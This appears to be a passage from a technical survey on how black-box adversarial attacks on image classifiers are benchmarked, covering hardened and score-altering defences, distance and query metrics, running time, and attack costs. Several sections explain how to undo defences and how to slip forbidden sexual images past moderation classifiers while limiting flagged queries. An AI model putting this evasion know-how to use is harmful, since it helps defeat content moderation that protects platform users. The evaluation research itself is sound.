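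All these results on hardened ImageNet networks use l∞ bounds. For l2, we have only the results on the mildly hardened Inception-v3, where the surrogate attack GFCS won, and on the handwritten-digit classifier, where the attacks had no surrogates. We don't know whether GFCS would keep its lead over Square Attack against a strongly hardened ImageNet network under l2. GFCS takes every direction from its surrogates, so with ordinary surrogates it would probably do worse, as TREMBA and BASES did.

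The ranking of the victims also depends on the attack. *RobustBlack* includes a defence that combines a hardened network with an ordinary one to stay accurate on unaltered images. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks used to rank defences, this defence did slightly better than the Swin-L. But LGV fooled it on 2.57% of images, compared with 1.03% for the Swin-L, probably because its ordinary network shares the weaknesses of ordinary surrogates.

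### Victims that alter their answers

A victim can also interfere with the attack's search. BlackboxBench includes two defences that do this without retraining. Random Noise Defense (RND) adds random noise to every image before classifying it. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the returned scores rather than the image, so that an attack following those scores searches in the wrong direction.

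Noise does the most harm to attacks that rely on small differences. Suppose noise gives each reported margin a standard deviation of 0.02, and an attack must detect whether a change has lowered the margin by 0.004. The difference between two reported margins has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028, seven times the effect. Averaging k queries for each image divides the noise by √k, so the attack needs 50 queries per image to make the noise as small as the effect. If a step lowers the margin by 0.13, one query per image is usually enough.

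This matches what Zheng and colleagues found in targeted attacks at an l∞ bound of 0.03 and a cap of 100,000 queries. RND mainly raised the number of queries and reduced success rates only a little. With adversarial training, successful attacks used about as many queries as on the ordinary network, but far fewer attacks succeeded. A ranking by queries alone would make adversarial training look useless. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks classify only 43% to 63% of them correctly, compared with 76% for the original.

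Noise also complicates scoring. An image close to the decision boundary may get a wrong label once and the correct label on the next ten tries. An experimenter who stops at the first wrong label would count this as a success, even though an attacker couldn't rely on it.

AAA works without randomness. A simplified rule shows how. Divide the possible margins into intervals of width 0.1 and reverse the order within each interval:

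reported margin = lower end + upper end − true margin.

A true margin of 0.28 becomes 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.22, and 0.24 becomes 0.26, so an attacker who lowers the true margin from 0.28 to 0.24 sees it rise. The predicted class stays the same, but ordinary users see slightly wrong scores. The table applies this rule to some of the steps SimBA and GFCS took in the earlier cat photograph example, counting 0.300 as the top of its interval.

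| Step | True margin | Reported margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, +q₁ | 0.300 to 0.304 | 0.200 to 0.396 | discard |
| SimBA, −q₁ | 0.300 to 0.296 | 0.200 to 0.204 | discard, wrongly |
| GFCS, first surrogate gradient | 0.300 to 0.170 | 0.200 to 0.130 | keep |
| GFCS, second surrogate gradient | 0.170 to 0.060 | 0.130 to 0.040 | keep |
| GFCS, later ODS direction | 0.060 to 0.030 | 0.040 to 0.070 | discard, wrongly |

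SimBA can't leave its starting point unless a single step takes the true margin below 0.2, and its steps are far too small for that. GFCS crosses two intervals before it gets stuck. A defence like this can therefore change the ranking of attacks depending on how far each one moves the margin per step, which query counts on an undefended victim don't measure.

The real AAA comes in two versions, one based on linear functions and one on a sine wave. Zheng and colleagues found that it markedly cut the success rates of score-based attacks within a small number of queries, and considered it the best lightweight defence they tried. They don't describe adapting the attacks to counter it.

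That matters because an attacker who knows the rule can often undo it. In the simplified version, applying the formula a second time gives back the true margin. Random logit scaling, which multiplies the victim's raw scores by a random number, avoids a fixed rule. But if all the scores in an answer share the same factor, it cancels out of a ratio. With raw scores z₁ for the correct class and z₂ and z₃ for its two closest rivals, the attacker could track

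(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

which reaches zero when the first rival catches up, whatever the factor.

Results on another obstacle, processing images before classifying them, suggest how much such knowledge can help an attack. *RobustBlack* cites work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini in which hard-label attacks that ignored this step became about seven times less effective, while attacks designed around it easily overcame it.

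An attacker who can't undo AAA's changes to the scores can still use a hard-label attack, which relies only on the predicted class. AAA doesn't alter that class, so the attack gets the same responses as it would without the defence. In the targeted tests by Zheng and colleagues, the hard-label attacks SFA and RayS succeeded on more than 70% of images even against adversarial training and RND, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. A score-altering defence therefore can't reduce the best attacker's success rate below what RayS or SFA achieves from labels alone, although it can force that attacker to make the extra queries that hard-label attacks need.

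## What does a count of queries at one bound leave out?

An attack's success rate depends on two limits, the number of queries and the l2 distance, and the fixed-bound test varies only the first. For a given image, let d(q) be the l2 distance to the closest adversarial example an attack has found after q queries, and let S(q, ν) be the share of images for which d(q) ≤ ν. S never decreases as q or ν increases. A success curve plots S against q at one value of ν.

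### Distance against queries

Papers on hard-label attacks usually fix several query counts instead of a bound, and give the mean or median distance at each. The median converts directly into a success rate, because the median distance after q queries is at most ν when the attack has succeeded on at least half the images at that bound. A curve of median distance against queries is therefore the 50% contour line of success rate as a function of queries and bound.

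The mean distance depends on the whole slice:

mean d(q) = ∫ (1 − S(q, ν)) dν, for ν from 0 upwards.

The mean distance is only a loose guide to success at a given bound ν. If the mean is m, at most a share m/ν of the images can be further than ν from their originals.

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured mean l2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives some of their untargeted results against a vision transformer. ConViT, one of the surrogates, is also a transformer.

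| Attack | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQBA | ConViT | 12.9 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| HopSkipJump | none | 37.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

As on Inception-v4, Sign-OPT overtakes HopSkipJump as the number of queries grows, moving from last place to third while HopSkipJump drops from third to last. Ma and colleagues conclude that their attack, Prior-OPT, significantly surpasses all the others in untargeted attacks. That holds here at 5,000 and 10,000 queries if Prior-OPT has both surrogates, but at 1,000 queries SQBA's mean distance was less than half of Prior-OPT's.

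An attack's early results depend heavily on where it starts. When Ma and colleagues started the single-surrogate Prior-OPT from an adversarial example built on its surrogate, the mean distance at 1,000 queries fell from 42.8 to 29.1. At 10,000 queries it fell only from 5.2 to 5.0.

Sign-OPT's mean of 4.6 at 10,000 queries guarantees a success rate of at least 62% at the looser standard bound, which is 12.27 for this victim. At ν = 5 it guarantees only 8%. The true rates could be much higher, but we can't determine them from the mean.

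Ma and colleagues also summarise a whole run in one number, the area under the curve of distance against queries. The early part of a run, when distances are large, contributes heavily to this area. If the published points are joined with straight lines, HopSkipJump's area is about a tenth smaller than Sign-OPT's, although Sign-OPT's adversarial examples were closer to the originals at 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 queries.

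### From distances to success at a bound

A single run of an attack that minimises distance gives a result for every bound ν, because the attack succeeds at the first query for which d(q) ≤ ν. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) compared four such attacks with its own Bayes attack at three l2 bounds, with a cap of 1,000 queries. An image counted as a success if the attack found an adversarial example within the bound and the query cap. These are the success rates on ResNet-50.

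| Attack | ν = 5 | ν = 10 | ν = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| OPT | 7.6% | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Bayes attack | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

The Boundary Attack is third at ν = 5 and last at ν = 20. Its lead over OPT at the tight bound is less than one percentage point on fewer than 1,000 images, so it could be chance. OPT's lead of 5.6 points at the loose bound is less likely to be chance. The top two attacks keep their places at all three bounds.

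The Bayes attack searches inside the bound from its first query. It uses a statistical model of the victim model's outputs to choose the next change, and it avoids changes close to ones that have failed. Its successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 55 to 64 queries on average, compared with more than 840 for Sign-OPT, which starts far outside the bound and has to move inward. But the Bayes attack stops at its first success, so a result at a tighter bound requires a new run. Square Attack also requires a new run, because its proposals always have length ν. Mapping the whole surface would therefore take many more runs for these attacks than for Sign-OPT.

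The bound also affects how we explain an attack's success. The Bayes attack searches only smooth, low-frequency changes, so Shukla and colleagues gave Sign-OPT the same restriction to see how much it helped. On ResNet-50, the restricted Sign-OPT succeeded on 14.0% of images at ν = 5, 29.3% at ν = 10 and 56.0% at ν = 20. The restriction alone therefore closed 4%, 37% and 54% of the gap between unrestricted Sign-OPT and the Bayes attack, so a reader who saw only the results at ν = 5 would conclude that low frequencies hardly matter.

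### Scoring an attack over all distances

A benchmark can avoid choosing a bound by averaging over all of them. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, did this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Their score, called optimality, compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved. For one victim model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run every attack on every image, and record the smallest successful change that each one finds within the query limit.
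2. For each image, take the smallest change found by any attack. Together these form an imaginary best attack.
3. Let ε₀ be the distance at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image.
4. For each attack, plot the share of images that the model still classifies correctly against the allowed distance, and measure the area A under this curve from 0 to ε₀. A stronger attack has a smaller area.
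5. Compute

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A_best),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that matches the best one at every distance scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the average over several models.

The score and a fixed-bound test can give conflicting results. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find changes of these lengths.

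| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Best of both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Here ε₀ is 4. Each attack's area is its average length, with lengths above 4 counted as 4. This gives 2.5 for A, 2.75 for B and 2.25 for the best attack. A's optimality is (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) ≈ 0.86. This is higher than B's, but at a bound of 3, A succeeds on two images and B succeeds on three.

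The score also depends on the hardest image. If we add a fifth image on which both attacks need a length of 20, ε₀ rises to 20. A's change of 5 on the third image then counts in full, and both attacks score 0.97, although one had a clear lead on the first four images.

Optimality doesn't require choosing a bound, but it still requires a query limit. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's scores, and backward passes, which compute its gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. AttackBench fixes the number of queries and averages over distance, while a success curve fixes the distance and varies the number of queries.

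A backward pass requires the model's weights, so these are white-box attacks, and their ranking doesn't apply to the black-box attacks compared here. Cinà and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. The method would transfer easily, with only forward passes to count, although attacks that work at a fixed bound would need a separate search for the smallest bound at which they succeed. AttackBench runs such a search for its fixed-bound white-box attacks.

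In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call the success rate "highly sensitive" to the chosen bound and warn that an attack can do well at one bound and poorly at others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect for defences in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under attack, and 17 moved by at least five places when the l2 bound was varied.

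For example, at the usual l2 bound of 0.5, one of these models stays correct on 70.3% of images and another on 58.9%. Their curves cross at larger bounds, and the second model scores slightly higher on an index that covers all distances, 60.4 against 59.5.

These are white-box results about defences, so they don't show how often black-box attacks change rank. But Scionis and colleagues covered both axes of the surface. They recorded the distance every ten queries and built combinations of attacks for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. A black-box benchmark could do the same.

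### Computing time

A query count also leaves out the time that the attacker's own computing takes.

Suya and colleagues raise this problem for transfer attacks, which researchers usually compare after an equal number of iterations on the surrogate, even though the time per iteration can differ greatly. For example, if one attack takes 6 seconds per iteration and another takes 60, the first completes 100 iterations in 10 minutes and the second in 100 minutes.

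Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks against a DenseNet-201 under two different limits, 100 iterations and 30 minutes per batch of images. With equal time, some attacks could run for more iterations and reached higher success rates. The researchers argue that an attacker has no reason to stop after a fixed number of iterations, since what matters is whether the attack succeeds, or whether it succeeds in the time available if there is a tight deadline.

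Two attacks can make the same number of passes through a model and still take different amounts of time. In AttackBench's l2 tests on ImageNet, the attacks DDN and BIM both used about 2,000 passes per image and had similar optimality, 98.6% and 97.3%. AttackBench lists a running time of 336 seconds for DDN and 1,252 seconds for BIM.

For attacks that query the victim, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time alongside the query count, because success rates can look different when time is the limit. A rough model is

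total time = Q · (t_victim + t_local),

where t_victim is the time the victim takes to answer and t_local is the attacker's computing time per query.

A query count leaves out the attacker's own computing time, which can change which attack is faster. On ResNet-50 at ν = 20, the Bayes attack averages 370 queries per image and Sign-OPT 938, with each failure counted as 1,000 queries. Suppose for illustration that the Bayes attack needs one second of computing per query to update its statistical model, and that Sign-OPT needs almost none. If the victim answers in 10 milliseconds, the Bayes attack takes about six minutes per image and Sign-OPT nine seconds. If a service makes the attacker wait one second for each answer, the Bayes attack takes about 12 minutes and Sign-OPT nearly 16. The Bayes attack is faster only when an answer takes longer than about 0.65 seconds. Query counts are therefore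 better for comparing attacks on victims that are slow or limit queries than on fast ones.

### Prices

A fixed price per query is easier to handle, since it multiplies every count by the same number. Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision with 50 images and a limit of 5,000 calls per image, and the attack succeeded on about 70% of them. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 calls, each image cost at most $7.50 and the whole test at most $375, which is no more than $11 for each of the roughly 35 adversarial examples.

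If every query costs the same, ranking attacks by price gives the same order as ranking them by mean queries with failures included. Using price also lets queries be compared with other expenses, such as computing time or training a surrogate.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Queries don't always cost the same. A social media site may use a classifier to block forbidden images, and an attacker who wants to get one past it has to send test images. If the classifier accepts a test image, the site simply posts it. If the classifier flags the image as forbidden, the site may restrict or close the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose a different cost for an attack:

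cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a query that the classifier flags. They recommend publishing both counts so that readers can insert their own costs.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested hard-label attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the image its original class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median l2 distance of 10. The last row is a version of OPT that they changed to avoid flagged queries. Its total is calculated from the increase they report.

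| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Modified OPT | about 1.7 million | 686 |

The four original attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries. The modified OPT needs by far the most total queries but the fewest flagged ones, 1.4 times fewer than HopSkipJump. It approaches the original image in tiny steps from the side that the classifier accepts, so it sends a huge number of unflagged queries for each flagged one.

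The modified attack makes 267 fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump but about 1.67 million more ordinary ones, so it is better only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be better. They think their l2 attacks are probably impractical for now.

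Trading extra queries for fewer flagged ones worked much better in an l∞ test on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a median distance of 32/255, the hard-label attack RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A modified RayS needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If a site restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook's rules suggested, the modified attack would need about 12 accounts instead of about 25, even though it makes more queries.

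This detector was much harder to evade than the research models, and Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding pixel values is probably why. They had to restrict RayS to changes in multiples of 1/255, which made its search coarser. This supports the earlier concern that query counts measured on unrounded images may be lower than the number needed against real services.

For untargeted score-based attacks that start at the original image, the flagged count adds no information to the query count. Every query before the first success returns the original class, so an attack that succeeds on query Q has sent Q − 1 flagged queries. GFCS had a median of 4 queries on ResNet-50, which means 3 flagged queries, far fewer than any hard-label attack in the table sends. But GFCS needs class scores and a surrogate, and Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security system would return scores.

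### What the changed image looks like

The l2 distance measures how much an image has changed, but not how visible the change is. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, from November 2026, evaluates its attack by image quality as well as success. The attack is built around a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. How much image-quality measures add to the information given by the l2 distance depends on which ones a paper uses.

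One common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, only restates the l2 distance. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(D / ‖δ‖₂²), in decibels.

In an image with D pixel values, any change of l2 length √(0.001·D) has a PSNR of exactly 30 decibels, whatever it looks like. A change of length 5 has a PSNR of 37.8 decibels on a 224 × 224 image and 40.3 on a 299 × 299 image.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, can separate changes of equal length. It compares small patches of the original and changed images and averages the results. For two patches with means a and b, variances σ_x² and σ_y², and covariance σ_xy, it is

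SSIM = (2ab + c₁) / (a² + b² + c₁) · (2σ_xy + c₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂).

The constants are usually c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. Identical patches score 1. The examples below all use a mid-grey patch and a root-mean-square change of √0.001, or about 8 steps out of 255. The noise is unrelated to the patch's pattern.

| Change | Patch | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel slightly brighter | flat | 0.998 |
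| Random noise | strongly textured, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Random noise | flat | 0.47 |

The l2 distance is the same for all three of these changes. SSIM penalises noise heavily on a plain surface such as a clear sky, where people notice it, and only slightly in grass or fabric, where it is hidden. Other measures compare the features that a trained network computes for the two images. These can capture larger patterns, but the result depends on the choice of network.

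These measures matter most for attacks that redraw part of an image. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 distance, although hardly anyone would notice the shift. An attack that generates natural-looking texture could likewise exceed an l2 bound without looking altered. Some attackers may not need an invisible change. The changes that fooled the commercial detector were noticeable, but they left the images' sexual content intact, which is what someone trying to post them would care about.

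Adding quality measures makes it harder to rank attacks. One attack may need fewer queries while another has better SSIM, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Papers can also choose different measures, so their results may not be comparable. Averaging image quality over successes has the same flaw as averaging query counts over successes, because the average leaves out the hard images on which an attack fails, and those images require larger changes.

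Testing at a fixed bound also affects image quality scores. Square Attack uses nearly all the allowed distance, while SimBA often stops well inside the bound. Comparing their image quality at ν = 12.27 would therefore partly measure how much of the bound each attack uses. Square Attack might score better if it ran at a tighter bound and used more queries.

One way to restore a single ranking is to set a minimum SSIM in advance and count the queries each attack needs to find a misclassified image that meets it. Older attacks would need adapting, because no operation enforces a minimum SSIM as simply as projection enforces an l2 bound. Experimenters would have to add a slower search for an image that meets the minimum, or reject results that fall below it afterwards.
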